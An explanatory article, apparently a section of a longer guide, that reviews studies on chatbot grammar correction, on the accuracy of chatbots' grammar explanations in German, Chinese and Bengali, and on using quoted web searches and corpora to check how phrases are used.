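Park and colleagues tell a large model to find as many errors as it can, then pass its output and the learner's sentence to a smaller model trained to undo the needless changes. They train the smaller model on the experts' corrections and on a version of each sentence that keeps the large model's good edits but restores the learner's wording everywhere else. On BEA-2019, the deliberately overcorrected text scored 54.6. The best version of the second step raised the score to 75.7, while recall fell only from 69% to 68%. This method keeps more of the real corrections than telling a model to be careful, but it needs a second, specially trained model that an ordinary chatbot user doesn't have.

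### Human and model proofreaders

Human proofreaders also go beyond grammar, so chatbots aren't obviously worse in this respect. *Comparing human and LLM proofreading in L2 writing* (Sung, Csuros and Sung, 2025) examined 656 essays by 328 college students from ten places in Asia. Five professional proofreaders had already edited the essays to make them fully intelligible, and the researchers gave the unedited originals to GPT-4o and two small open models.

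Human and model proofreading both produced more natural combinations of neighbouring words, but the models made larger changes to the vocabulary. GPT-4o's versions contained about 20 more distinct words per essay than the originals, although they were only six words longer on average. The human versions gained less than one distinct word per essay. Unlike the human proofreaders, all three models shifted towards rarer and more abstract words.

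The models also changed the structure of sentences, using more clauses, more nouns made from verbs or adjectives, and fewer plain sentences with *be* as the main verb. GPT-4o added about 138 adjectives before nouns per 10,000 words, compared with 18 for the human proofreaders. One edited version changed a student's "become the social problem" to "become a significant social problem", which corrects the article but also adds *significant*. In another essay, "I often can smell" became "I often catch a whiff", which doesn't mean quite the same thing.

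The comparison is a little unfair to the models because the human proofreaders were told not to rewrite the text, add content or change its organisation, but the models' prompt didn't include these limits. Some of the difference may therefore come from the instructions. No one asked readers which versions were better.

Human proofreaders don't provide a fixed standard, because they differ in how much they change. When all five proofreaders edited the same eight essays, the average number of words changed per essay ranged from 40 to about 60, depending on the proofreader. Sung and colleagues cite a study by Harwood in which fourteen proofreaders made between 113 and 472 changes to the same essay, some introducing new errors. The three models, by contrast, tended to change vocabulary and sentence structure in much the same way, so switching models may not help a learner who wants a lighter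 edit.

### How 97% and 65 can both be right

Šekrst and Kovačić checked whether the models repaired 39 known errors, which is close to measuring recall. A needless change elsewhere in a sentence would not have lowered the 97%. The models seem to have made few such changes to those fifteen sentences, since their GLEU scores were between 0.94 and 0.98. Most of the errors were plain and had an obvious repair, so there was little room for alternative corrections.

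Essays contain harder cases. Labib and colleagues found that the fine-tuned GPT-4o matched the reference on 96% of spelling errors, 85% of agreement errors and 82% of missing articles and similar words, but on only 48% of wrongly chosen verbs and 41% of wrongly chosen nouns. Several words may fit in the same place, so the model may choose a good one that the expert did not. Just over half of the adjectives and adverbs it inserted were absent from the reference.

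A chatbot can score 65 even if far fewer than 35% of its corrections are bad. Claude Sonnet 4.5's precision on BEA-2019 was 63%, so about 37 of every 100 edits did not match the reference. If the judges' verdict on GPT-4o applied here, about 27 of those 37 would be at least as good as the expert's version, leaving around 10 that were worse. This estimate is rough and probably too favourable, because the GPT-4o figure comes from a model trained to edit lightly. Still, the resulting 90% is much closer to the 97% than to the 65.

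Scores also depend heavily on the test set. With the same instructions and examples, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 59 on the sentences that Karpo and Chernodub used for development and 75 on the final test.

### What needless changes cost a learner

A valid but unnecessary change does little harm to someone who just needs a clear email, as long as the meaning survives, but it misleads someone trying to learn from the corrections. A learner who sees the eager system's 16 changes cannot tell that only 8 of them match an expert's repairs. If the others are matters of taste, the learner may spend as much effort on the choice between *smell* and *catch a whiff* as on a missing article, and may stop using a phrase that was fine. A learner who notices that some changes are arbitrary may also start to ignore the necessary ones.

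A teacher who reads only the corrected version of an essay could also easily miss problems that the student still has. In Sung and colleagues' study, after the models had proofread the essays, it was harder to tell weaker students from stronger ones by how naturally they combined words.

Learners can reduce the risk by asking for two versions, as Woollaston and colleagues did: one that corrects only definite errors and one that sounds more natural. They can compare the first with their own text to see what to fix, then compare it with the second to see which changes are optional. They can also ask the chatbot to justify each change, though its explanation may be wrong, or search the web to see whether other people use a phrase it removed. The first version will miss some errors, so a sentence it leaves unchanged may still be wrong.

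## Are the grammar rules that chatbots give correct?

A chatbot can correct a sentence perfectly and then give a false reason for the change. This does little harm to someone who only wants to send the sentence. For someone learning the language, a false reason may be worse than none, because it affects every similar sentence they write afterwards.

### A good correction with a bad reason

A learner of German wrote *dass integrationsprozes entwickelt sich schneller* ("that integration process develops faster"). The corrected clause, *dass ein Integrationsprozess sich schneller entwickelt*, adds an article, fixes the spelling and moves the verb *entwickelt* to the end. In *GEE! Grammar Error Explanation with Large Language Models*, Song, Krishna and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to explain each change. Its explanation for moving the verb was that "the verb should be positioned after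 the subject in a German sentence".

The learner could test this rule on the original clause, where *entwickelt* already came straight after its subject. If the rule were true, the verb would not have needed to move. It moved because *dass* ("that") introduces a subordinate clause, and in German subordinate clauses the conjugated verb normally goes at the end.

A learner who believed GPT-4's rule might write *weil der Zug kommt heute* ("because the train is coming today") instead of *weil der Zug heute kommt*. The rule also fails in main clauses, where the verb comes second even when that puts it before the subject, as in *Heute kommt der Zug* ("The train is coming today").

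Testing a rule on the original sentence doesn't always show that the rule is wrong. Another learner wrote *mit 2 Zimmer* ("with 2 rooms"), which should be *mit 2 Zimmern*. GPT-4 explained that German needs the dative case here to indicate the number of rooms. The noun does need the dative, but because of the preposition *mit*, not the number. The false reason fits both the mistake and the correction, so it causes trouble only in a new sentence, where the learner may write *Ich habe 2 Zimmern* ("I have 2 rooms") instead of *Ich habe 2 Zimmer*.

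The researchers gave GPT-4 each learner's sentence along with a human correction, so it only had to explain the correction. An ordinary chatbot usually writes both, and its explanation is not a record of how it arrived at the correction. A model trained on a great deal of German text can give *entwickelt* at the end a high probability. The explanation is further generated text that depends more on how people write about German grammar, so it isn't guaranteed to match the correction.

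### How explanations go wrong

GPT-4's statement about the position of the verb is a *false rule*, since German has no such rule. A chatbot can also *misapply a real rule*. One correction changed *jeder Mensch* ("each person") to *jedem Menschen*, and GPT-4 explained that the noun had to be plural to agree with *jedem*. But *jedem* goes only with singular nouns. The *-en* here marks the dative singular, as it does in a small class of German nouns. A learner who looked up *Mensch* would find *Menschen* listed as the plural and might conclude that GPT-4's explanation was right.

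Sometimes a chatbot presents a preference as a rule. A learner wrote *Brauchst du etwas hilfe?* ("Do you need some help?"), where the only clear mistake is the lowercase *h*. The human correction also removed *etwas* ("some"), and GPT-4 explained that the word was unnecessary. But *Brauchst du etwas Hilfe?* is ordinary German, and the learner may now avoid a good phrase. Asking a chatbot to explain every change makes this more likely, because it implies that every change has a rule behind it.

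An explanation may also describe *an invented error*. For one short sentence, GPT-4 said that the pronoun *Sie* had moved, although it was in the same place relative to the verb in both versions. If the chatbot *misses an error*, the learner gets no explanation. A chatbot may also present *a disputed rule as settled*, even though some good writers and grammarians follow it and others don't.

### A rule that grammarians dispute

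Šekrst and Kovačić included this sentence in their test of six models: "Neither the results nor the methodology suggests that the hypothesis are correct." The verb *are* is wrong because *hypothesis* is singular, but the choice between *suggests* and *suggest* is disputed. *Suggests* agrees with the nearer noun, *methodology* (*proximity agreement*), while *suggest* agrees with the whole phrase (*notional agreement*).

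GPT-4o switched between the two forms without comment. GPT-5.2 chose one, explained the proximity rule, and added that the plural verb would be possible if the nouns were reversed. Claude Opus 4.6 considered both forms in its answer before choosing one, and explained the competing rules.

GPT-5.2's explanation would serve a learner well in most examinations. But a learner who knew only that rule might later think *suggest* was a mistake in somebody else's writing. Claude's answer is more useful because it shows which verb had to change and which didn't have to.

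The models had been prompted to give these explanations. When Šekrst and Kovačić pasted their twenty sentences into ChatGPT without any instructions, as many students would, it returned corrected versions without explaining the changes. This consumer version ran on GPT-5.2, the same model that had explained the proximity rule. Learners who want a rule may therefore have to ask for it. Otherwise, they have to work it out by comparing their sentence with the correction, and may well get it wrong.

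### How often GPT-4's explanations were wrong in 2023

Song and colleagues first tested GPT-4 with a simple prompt containing one worked example. They gave it 30 pairs of German sentences, five from each of six proficiency levels, and checked which changes its explanations mentioned. GPT-4 explained 60.2% of the changes (recall). Of the changes it described, 67.5% were correct (precision), and the rest had not happened or were wrongly described.

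Neither figure measures how many of the rules were true, because a change counted as right if GPT-4 had described it correctly, whatever reason it gave. The published counts are also inconsistent. Song and colleagues report 120 changes mentioned by GPT-4 and 90 found by hand. At 67.5% precision, 81 of the 120 would be right, which is 90% of the 90 found by hand, not the reported 60.2%. The result is best read as evidence that GPT-4 often failed to identify correctly what had changed.

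When the researchers added a handmade list of the changes to the prompt, recall rose to 82.4% and precision to 86.2%, so they built a two-step pipeline that produces such a list automatically.

1. **Finding the changes.** A program compares the two sentences and marks the stretches that differ. A language model then divides these into the smallest changes that a teacher would explain separately, and labels each as an insertion, deletion, replacement or relocation.
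2. **Explaining them.** GPT-4 receives both sentences, the list of changes and sample explanations written for that language. It gives a one-sentence reason for each change and names the type of error.

Suppose a learner writes *Ich möchte machen ein termin* ("I would like to make an appointment"), and the correction is *Ich möchte einen Termin machen*. The first step finds three changes, each with its own rule: *machen* moves to the end, *ein* becomes *einen* and *termin* gets a capital letter. GPT-4 can then explain the changes one by one. A plain text comparison might have treated the last three words as one large replacement. For the first step in German, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 on 500 sentence pairs they had annotated by hand. For Chinese, GPT-4 with a detailed prompt worked better.

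Language teachers then checked the explanations, two for German and one for Chinese.

| Teachers' verdict | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 1,865 (93.9%) | 296 (98.0%) |
| Change wrongly described | 65 | 1 |
| Wrong reason | 29 | 3 |
| Wrong type of error | 12 | 2 |
| Invented error | 15 | 0 |
| All explanations | 1,986 | 302 |

The 60.2% and 93.9% figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is coverage, the share of all changes that GPT-4 mentioned, and the second is the share of its explanations that the teachers accepted. A fairer comparison uses coverage in both cases. In a separate test, the first step found 92.3% of the German changes, and in the main evaluation GPT-4 explained 1,986 of the 2,082 changes on its lists, or 95.4%. Multiplying these two percentages gives coverage of about 88%, still a large improvement on 60%.

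Only 29 of the German explanations, or 1.5%, gave a wrong reason. Eleven of those began with a mistake in the list of changes. Four involved the position of German verbs, and GPT-4 had overlooked a preposition such as *mit* in three. Most of the other faults were less serious. In 31 cases, for example, the explanation left out the word that the correction had inserted or deleted.

The true rate of unhelpful explanations was probably higher, because the researchers told the teachers not to mark merely imprecise explanations as wrong. One Chinese correction replaced the noun for "seriousness" with the adjective for "serious". GPT-4 said that the adjective was the correct word for "serious", which is true but doesn't explain why the noun was wrong. The Chinese sentences were also easier, with about half as many changes per sentence as the German ones.

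The two German teachers checked the same 96 sentence pairs and did not always agree on what was wrong. At least one of them found a fault in GPT-4's output in 23 pairs, but they marked the same faults in only five. Since two experienced teachers can differ this much, an error rate of a few percent is only approximate.

A learner can imitate the pipeline by pasting in both versions of a sentence, asking the chatbot to list every change, and only then asking for the reasons. This won't reproduce the 93.9%, which also depended on a specially trained model and carefully written examples. But the learner can at least check the list against the two sentences before reading the reasons.

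### What a true rule can leave out

A true rule may still not be the one the learner needs. Knight, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une explication*, describe part of L2-Bench, a set of tests for AI systems used in language teaching. The researchers work at Oxford University Press and the University of Oxford. Their tests examine feedback in six dimensions:

- *Diagnostic accuracy* is whether the feedback identifies the right problem in the right place and what the learner meant to say.
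- *Awareness of appropriacy* is whether it considers the situation. A job application, for instance, can be grammatical but too informal.
- *Causes of error* concerns why the mistake happened, such as the influence of word order in the learner's first language.
- *Prioritisation* is whether the feedback concentrates on what will help this learner most.
- *Guidance for improvement* is help with doing better next time. A teacher might say that a paragraph contains three agreement errors and ask the learner to find them.
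- *Supporting self-regulation* is whether the feedback encourages learners to set goals and check their own work.

Mistakes are hard to diagnose because one mistake can have several causes. Knight and colleagues give the example of a wrong past-tense form. The learner may not know the form, may not have realised what the context required, or may have overlooked agreement with the subject. Each cause calls for different help, and a chatbot that presents one cause as certain may explain a rule the learner already knows.

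In a preliminary evaluation of leading models, Knight and colleagues observed feedback that corrected every minor error or called something wrong without giving a reason. Some feedback dealt with grammar but ignored whether the language suited its purpose. Models also gave inconsistent feedback, or a definite diagnosis where several were plausible. Some feedback treated the usage of one variety of English as correct everywhere, as a chatbot would if it called "discuss about" wrong without mentioning that many speakers in India and Nigeria use it.

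Knight and colleagues don't report how often each failure occurred, so their work is more useful for learning what can go wrong than for judging how reliable chatbots are. The benchmark also covers only single replies, so it doesn't test follow-up questions, which might clear up a vague explanation or mislead the learner further.

Part of diagnosing an error is recognising which structure the learner was trying to use. In *Exploiting the English Grammar Profile for L2 grammatical analysis with LLMs*, Bannò, Karanasou and colleagues (2026) compared how well language models and programs with handwritten rules do this, using 12 points from a catalogue of more than 1,200 points of English grammar. They counted a structure as an unsuccessful attempt if it appeared in the corrected sentence but not in the learner's version. Language models did better on average, especially where the answer depended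 on meaning or social context, but handwritten rules worked better for structures recognisable from word forms and word order alone. Older grammar software may therefore still be useful for checking some of these structures.

### Languages other than English

The German and Chinese results may not hold for languages with less text for models to learn from. For *How Ready Are Generative Pre-trained Large Language Models*, Maity, Deroy and Sarkar (2024) collected 3,402 faulty Bengali sentences from school examination papers and social media, and asked nine models to correct them and explain the errors. GPT-4 Turbo did best, but teachers judged 35.89% of its explanations wrong, along with 27.32% of the error types it named.

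One four-word sentence read *sondhya ondhokar namiya esechhe*, literally "evening darkness having descended has come". A human expert changed *sondhya* to *sondhyar* ("of the evening") and replaced the colloquial verb form *esechhe* with the literary *asiyachhe*, to match the literary form *namiya*. GPT-4 Turbo missed both errors and instead changed *namiya*, which the expert had left alone, calling it a spelling mistake.

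This 35.89% can't fairly be compared with the 6% of faulty explanations in the German study. Maity and colleagues had the model find and correct the errors as well as explain them, so a bad correction could lead to a bad explanation. The teachers also judged the explanations against those of a human expert, so they could have counted a valid alternative as wrong. The writers were mostly Bengali speakers rather than L2 learners. Above all, the result is old, so although it shows that GPT-4 Turbo was unreliable at explaining Bengali grammar, it doesn't show how well a model from late 2026 would do.

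#### Current models on hard sentences

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) provides more recent evidence, although it tested whether models can detect errors, not explain them. It evaluated 53 models, released up to June 2026, in 30 languages ranging from English and German to Fijian and Dzongkha. Professional linguists wrote sentences that tested difficult points of each language and checked one another's work. The researchers considered only sentences that at least two of five models got wrong, then chose the hardest. Each language had 100 sentences, half of them correct, and the models had to answer yes or no to whether each sentence contained a grammar or spelling problem.

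The main score is the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of faulty sentences that the model flagged, and FN is the number it missed. TN is the number of correct sentences that it accepted, and FP is the number it wrongly flagged. A perfect model has an MCC of 1, and guessing gives about 0. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, flagged 78% of the faulty sentences and accepted 58% of the correct ones. For a set of 100 sentences, half of them faulty, that means TP = 39, FN = 11, TN = 29 and FP = 21, which gives an MCC of about 0.37. The model's reported average MCC across the languages was 0.36. More than half of the models scored no better than chance.

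Chatbots still do much better than guessing on everyday grammar. When Burkert and colleagues tested models on sentences that they had not selected for difficulty, scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.94, the score of Gemini 3.1 Pro. If misses and false alarms are equally common, a score of 0.68 corresponds to about 84 correct answers out of 100, and 0.94 to about 97.

Among the hard sentences, the models flagged on average fewer than half of the faulty ones. One Finnish example, from a separately published set, uses *Thaimaaseen* for "to Thailand", where the standard form is *Thaimaahan*. Three of the five models used to select the sentences accepted it. Native speakers also make many of the errors in the test, so these errors probably appear often in training text. Burkert and colleagues suggest that models learn how people actually write, and therefore accept forms that are wrong by grammar-book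 rules.

A chatbot can't explain an error that it doesn't detect, so on sentences as hard as these, even Gemini 3.1 Pro could have explained at most 78% of the errors. The real figure would be lower if it sometimes answered yes because it mistook something correct for an error, which a yes-or-no test can't show.

Most models did better when they generated reasoning before answering. GPT-5.5's score rose from −0.07 to 0.18 at the highest setting, but Mistral Small 4's fell by 0.28. Accuracy also varied between attempts, typically by 22 percentage points between the best and worst of three runs in the same language at the models' usual settings. A learner who gets opposite answers to the same question in two separate chats has good reason to check another source.

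#### Whether the gap has narrowed

The M-GATE grammar scores cannot show whether models are better at German than at Khmer, because each language has its own test sentences and one set may be harder. Burkert and colleagues do compare languages in a translation test that uses the same English sentences for every language. Over the period covered by their models, the average score for the ten languages with the least support rose from 0.33 to 0.51 out of 1, while the score for the nine best-supported languages other than English rose only from 0.82 to 0.85. The gap in translation has narrowed but is still wide. Newer models also tend to do better on the Nepali grammar test.

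It is less certain whether explanations have improved as much. Bengali is not among the 30 languages, and M-GATE doesn't test explanations, so it can't show how the 35.89% figure has changed. False rules about common errors are probably rarer now than in 2023, at least in widely used languages, because the best models detect nearly all such errors. The answers about *neither…nor* also suggest progress since GPT-4o, but they concern a single sentence. Learners still have good reason to check rules about difficult points or in languages with little text online.

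### Why a false rule sounds certain

A chatbot often states a false rule in the same tone as a true one, whereas a teacher who is unsure may hesitate or offer to look the rule up. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces this to two stages of training. The paper uses *hallucination* to mean a plausible but false statement.

In the first stage, a model learns the patterns of a huge collection of text. Kalai and colleagues compare generating a true statement with an apparently easier task, sorting statements into true and false. Suppose half the statements in a mixture are true, and the model's probabilities are used to sort them. Then, roughly,

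share of generated statements that are false ≥ 2 × share of statements sorted wrongly

If the model would make mistakes on 10% of the statements on some topic when sorting them into true and false, at least about 20% of the statements it generates on that topic should be false. The full formula subtracts two terms, which are small when there are many more possible wrong answers than right ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. The result holds even if the training text contains no errors.

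A model can sort statements more reliably when they follow a pattern. Spelling largely does, so models seldom misspell words. Birthdays follow no pattern, and if 20% of those in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model at this stage to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They don't discuss grammar rules, but their argument suggests that the risk of error will vary from rule to rule. It should be low for the *-s* in *she works*, which is regular and extremely common. The Finnish form for "to Thailand" and the preposition that follows a rare verb are more like birthdays, because a model may get them right only if that particular fact was in its training text. Real training text also contains false and oversimplified rules, which a model can reproduce.

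The second stage is meant to make the model more useful and truthful, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know", so developers who train models to do well on these tests end up rewarding guesses.

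A different marking scheme would change this. If a wrong answer cost one point, the average result of guessing would be

*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

Guessing would then raise a model's expected score only when the model was more likely than not to be right. Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to stop penalising admissions of uncertainty, because adding a few tests for hallucination would leave most of the incentive to guess in place.

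Their account explains why otherwise strong models can still give false rules, but it doesn't predict how many a learner will meet. It also doesn't imply that false rules are inevitable, since a model can decline to answer. A confident tone is weak evidence that a rule is true. A learner can ask the chatbot whether grammar books disagree on the point, which may reveal a dispute that the first answer left out, but the second answer comes from the same model and can also be wrong.

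### Compared with searching for a rule

Searching the web for a grammar rule has its own risks. None of these studies compared chatbots' rules with those on web pages, so any comparison has to be based on how the two tools work.

Web pages often conflict. Someone who searches for verb agreement after *neither…nor* may find one site that requires agreement with the nearer noun and another that accepts both forms. This is frustrating for a learner who wants a quick answer, but it shows them that the point is disputed, which they would not have learned from GPT-4o's unexplained choice of one form.

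Web pages also simplify grammar rules. A lesson for beginners may give the rule that the German verb comes second and leave subordinate clauses for later. The rule is sound for the sentences in that lesson, but a learner who applies it to a clause with *dass* will make the same mistake that GPT-4's false rule allows. A chatbot applies a rule for the learner, but it may pick the wrong one, as GPT-4 did with *jedem Menschen*.

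The main advantage of a web page is that it usually has an identifiable publisher, and a teacher can read the same page and say whether it is right. A chatbot may explain the rule differently the next time a learner asks, and unless it links to a real page that supports the rule, nobody is responsible for the explanation.

For a common, clear-cut point of English grammar, a chatbot and a search engine will probably both lead to the right rule, and the chatbot's version will be easier to apply. A named source matters more when the point is rare or disputed. For smaller languages, a web search may not help much, because the shortage of text that makes a chatbot less reliable also leaves fewer pages to check it against. English accounts for about 41% of the pages in Common Crawl, a large archive of the web, and Fijian for about 0.0001%, so a learner of Fijian may need a printed grammar or a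 teacher.

Where good pages do exist, a chatbot's explanation can make them easier to find. A learner who doesn't know why *entwickelt* moved will have trouble knowing what to search for. If the chatbot mentions subordinate clauses, the learner can search for "German word order subordinate clause" and compare the chatbot's rule with one from a grammar guide.

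## Which tool shows how a phrase is really used?

No general rule explains why English speakers *depend on* something but are *independent of* it, so learners have to pick up such prepositions phrase by phrase. French and Spanish use *de* after their verbs for "depend", so a French or Spanish speaker may well write "It will depend of the weather". Looking at what other people write helps to settle such doubts.

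Linguists check how a phrase is really used by searching a *corpus*, a collection of real texts. A concordancer finds the occurrences of a word in the corpus and shows each on its own line with the word in the middle, so that patterns on either side are easy to see. In *data-driven learning*, students study these lines and work out for themselves how people use a phrase. Some teachers also teach a rougher method that uses the web as the corpus and a search engine as the concordancer.

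### Searching the web for a phrase

A search engine normally looks for related terms as well as the exact words of a query. Quotation marks limit the results to pages that contain the exact phrase. For "It will depend of the weather", a learner could proceed like this:

1. Search for "depend of the weather" and then for "depend on the weather", each in quotation marks. The phrases are equally long, so neither has a head start.
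2. If no alternative to *of* comes to mind, search for "depend * the weather". The asterisk is a *wildcard* that stands for one or more missing words, so the results could include *depend on the weather*, *depend upon the weather* or *depend largely on the weather*.
3. Compare the number of results for each version.
4. Read the snippets, the short extracts under the links, to see who wrote the phrase and whether they used it in the same way.

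Learners shouldn't skip the last step, because finding a phrase on the web doesn't show that it is correct. A search for just "depend of" can turn up "It will depend, of course, on the weather", a correct sentence whose preposition is *on*. Google's *How we're improving search results when you use quotes* explains that the search engine treats some punctuation marks as spaces. Other snippets may come from learners' essays, or from grammar pages that warn against "depend of".

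Han and Shin (2017), in *Teaching Google search techniques in an L2 academic writing context*, discuss a real example, "I will conduct a research on English learning". In July 2016, Google Books reported 57,700 results for "conduct a research" and 229,000 for "conduct research", which supports the version without *a*. The snippets showed that "conduct a research" was also common because a noun such as *study*, *proposal* or *project* came next, and the *a* belonged to that noun.

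The method can also help a learner choose between near-synonyms. In *How Can Search Engines Improve Your Writing?*, Acar, Geluso and Shiki cite searches by another researcher, Shei, that returned 22,400 results for "have been found to be contaminated", 15,200 with *infected* and only 1,140 with *polluted*. All three phrases are grammatical, so a grammar check would not have shown that the third is much rarer.

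### What learners have managed to do with it

Acar, Geluso and Shiki tried quoted searches with eight engineering students in Japan in November 2009. The students wrote four short texts in 40 minutes, including a description of their family and a recipe translated from Japanese. After 20 minutes of training, they had a week to check every sentence on Google in four-word blocks. Fewer than 100 results meant a possible mistake. They were also supposed to try other articles and prepositions in the same block.

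The students improved 53 of their 215 sentences, or about a quarter. For example, "I have present for you" became "I have a present for you". But the improved sentences were often still wrong, only less so. One student, describing a 90-year-old, changed "she is very buzzing" to "she is very fine". Acar alone judged the sentences and looked only for improvements, so the study doesn't show how many good phrases the students made worse. No comparison group revised the texts without Google, and the students would probably have caught some errors just by rereading their work. Acar and colleagues decline to conclude that search engines improve learners' writing skills.

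Han and Shin summarise a later study by Geluso of 25 first-year students in Japan. After a 40-minute lesson, the students used Google searches in quotation marks to revise half of 334 phrases they had written, going by the number of search results. Four native speakers of English rated how natural the phrases sounded, and those revised with Google scored 0.83 points higher on average. Han and Shin don't give the length of the scale, so it's unclear how big this difference is.

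Han and Shin's own study suggests which problems suit the method. They taught 18 Korean university students to use quotation marks and the asterisk in a four-day workshop, which gave 30 minutes of training each to articles, collocations (words that often go together) and paraphrasing. The students took a test before and after each session.

| Test | Before | After | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
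| Articles (out of 10) | 4.17 | 6.44 | 1.13 |
| Collocations (out of 10) | 6.61 | 7.11 | 0.29 |
| Paraphrasing (out of 15) | 11.06 | 12.17 | 0.43 |

The effect size expresses the gain in standard deviations. Only the gain for articles was statistically significant. A learner choosing an article has few options (*a* or *an*, *the*, or nothing) and can search for them all. For a collocation, the learner has to think of a suitable verb or recognise one among the wildcard results, which takes vocabulary that weaker students may lack. The students also started with their lowest scores on articles, so they had more room to improve there.

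The students took the second tests right after the training and could use Google during them. The gains therefore reflect what they could do with the tool and do not measure retention. With only eighteen participants and no comparison group, the study also cannot rule out a useful effect on collocations.

For homework, 15 of the students revised a paragraph and underlined 129 expressions that they had checked with quoted searches. Only 23 of the searches led students to correct an error, while 36 confirmed what they had already written. The others helped students rewrite an expression or add something new. Confirmation is useful, for instance, when a chatbot has replaced a phrase that was fine.

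### How often the larger number is right

In *Search right and thou shalt find*, Microsoft's Michael Gamon and the linguist Claudia Leacock tested the search-result counts themselves on a much larger scale. They took 18,241 sentences from essays that learners had written for Cambridge English exams, each containing an article or preposition error that an annotator had corrected. A program searched for part of the learner's wording and for the corrected version, and the test was whether the correction had more results. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

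The program tried queries of different lengths. The shortest had one word on each side of the error. These are the success rates with Google, leaving out pairs for which neither version had any results:

| Error in the learner's phrase | Pairs | Shortest query | Longer query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary preposition | 1,395 | 97% | 95% |
| Missing preposition | 2,208 | 30% | 85% |
| Wrong preposition | 5,632 | 66% | 82% |
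| Unnecessary article | 2,769 | 83% | 91% |
| Missing article | 5,520 | 39% | 91% |
| Wrong article | 717 | 71% | 78% |

With short queries, the counts did worse than guessing when a word was missing. Adding the missing word makes the phrase longer, and longer phrases tend to have fewer results, whether or not they are better English. The longer queries avoided this by comparing two four-word phrases, such as "is referred as the" and "is referred to as". Gamon and Leacock point out that this gives the correction a small advantage, because the faulty version includes an extra word of context that also has to match. Length also favours the correction when the error is an unnecessary word, since removing it shortens the phrase.

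The row for wrong prepositions is therefore the fairest test, and it is the row where "depend of" belongs. Both versions have the same length, and more context raised the success rate from 66% to 82%. But about a fifth of the longer queries found nothing for either version. Counting those as failures gives

0.818 × 0.788 ≈ 0.64

so the counts identified the right preposition in about 64% of all cases. Tossing a coin whenever both searches came back empty would raise that to about 75%, which still leaves one choice in four wrong.

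Choosing how long a phrase to search for takes some judgement. Gamon and Leacock give the example of "we rely most of friends". A search for "most of friends" leaves out *rely*, the word that requires *on*, so *of* may get more results than *on*. "Rely most on friends" includes the verb, but adding *we* as well produced no results. They examined 672 pairs in which the error had got more results than the correction, and in 370 of them the query had left out the words that determine the right choice.

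Sometimes the count is misleading, and only the snippets show why. Google once estimated 14 million pages for "have a lunch" and 2 million for "have lunch", although "have lunch" is the normal phrase. In nearly all the snippets for "have a lunch", another noun followed, as in *have a lunch break* or *have a lunch meeting*. A learner who relied on the counts would have wrongly changed "have lunch" to "have a lunch".

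The program also had an easier job than a learner, because it was given both the error and its correction and only had to choose between them. A learner must first suspect that a phrase is wrong and then think of an alternative. Acar and colleagues' students avoided the first problem by checking everything, but that takes a lot of searching. A text of 27 sentences with 12 words each has 81 four-word blocks to check, before the learner tries any alternatives.

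### Common errors on the web

A common error will return many search results. Acar and colleagues warn that nonstandard phrases from song lyrics could return millions, while a correct but unusual block of words could return fewer than 100. Their threshold would accept the nonstandard phrases and flag the correct wording as a possible error.

A web page's country of origin can help distinguish errors from good usage. Gamon and Leacock describe a study by Tetreault and Chodorow that compared "married to" with "married with" on web pages from different countries. "Married to" was 3.28 times as common on British pages but only 1.18 times as common on French pages, which suggests that French speakers of English overuse "with". A learner still has to read the snippets, because "married with two children" is good English.

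In a study by Geiller, described by Han and Shin, 17 French students used a version of Google that searched only 28 British and American websites, and they corrected about 52% of their errors. Any learner can do something similar with the *site:* operator, which limits a search to one site. If a newspaper's website has hundreds of pages with "depend on the" and a handful with "depend of the", the handful are probably slips or quotations.

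### Do these searches still work in 2026?

A Google search with the phrase in quotation marks does. Google's current help page lists quotation marks as the way to find an exact match. It also lists *site:* and *before:*, which finds documents last updated before a given date. A learner who adds *before:2022/11/01* to a quoted search can look for examples from before the release of ChatGPT, which are less likely to be a chatbot's writing.

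Google's list doesn't include the asterisk, but a guide from Newcastle University still teaches it as a stand-in for one to five words, as in "Solar * Panels". It may still work, but learners can't count on it and should check that the snippets contain their phrase with the gap filled.

Google moved its hit counts into the Tools menu in May 2024, and by November they had disappeared for some users, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Tests Dropping Results Count After Moving It Under Search Tools* (2024) reports. Danny Sullivan, Google's search liaison, said the counts could distract people and were "really broad estimates", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Explains Why Its Hiding Results Count In Search* (2024). They estimate the number of matching pages, not how often people have used a phrase, and Gamon and Leacock note that the estimates fluctuate over time.

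A lesson that tells students to pick the phrase with more results is therefore out of date, and was never very reliable. Students can still read the snippets, and Google has made this easier by building each one around the quoted phrase where it can. For actual frequencies, learners can use a corpus such as the Corpus of Contemporary American English (COCA), which counts occurrences in a fixed collection of texts and separates fiction from academic writing.

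Learners should also run these searches in the ordinary results rather than in AI Mode. Rijo explains that AI Mode breaks a request into many related searches instead of retrieving pages for the query as typed. That suits a broad question but not a comparison of two exact phrases. The "Web" filter under the search box shows plain text links.

### Examples that a chatbot makes up

A chatbot can answer the question about *depend* in seconds and add five example sentences. It makes these sentences up, which isn't a fault, since teachers do the same all the time and dictionary writers did so for most of the history of dictionaries. The COBUILD dictionary, which Collins built on a large corpus, broke with that practice. Flowerdew, in *Data-driven learning*, contrasts its definitions, based on authentic language, with "the fabricated examples of traditional dictionaries". COBUILD's entry for *brink*,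 for instance, is built around the word's typical phrase, *on the brink of*, and explains that what follows is usually something important, terrible or exciting.

A made-up sentence such as "Our plans depend on the weather" illustrates the pattern well. It may be better for teaching than a real one, because real sentences contain rare words and unfamiliar references. Unlike a search engine, a chatbot can write examples that use easy vocabulary, describe the learner's job, or contrast *depend on* with *independent of* in pairs.

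An example composed by a chatbot isn't evidence that people talk that way. It shows what the model produces, which can differ from human usage. When GPT-4o proofread student essays in the study by Sung and colleagues, it tended to use rarer and more abstract words than human proofreaders did. *More human than human?* (Zhang and Crosthwaite, 2025) compared 30 essays by L2 writers at an Australian university with 30 that ChatGPT-3.5 generated on the same topics. ChatGPT's vocabulary was more formal and complex, while the students used more varied words tied to personal and social matters.

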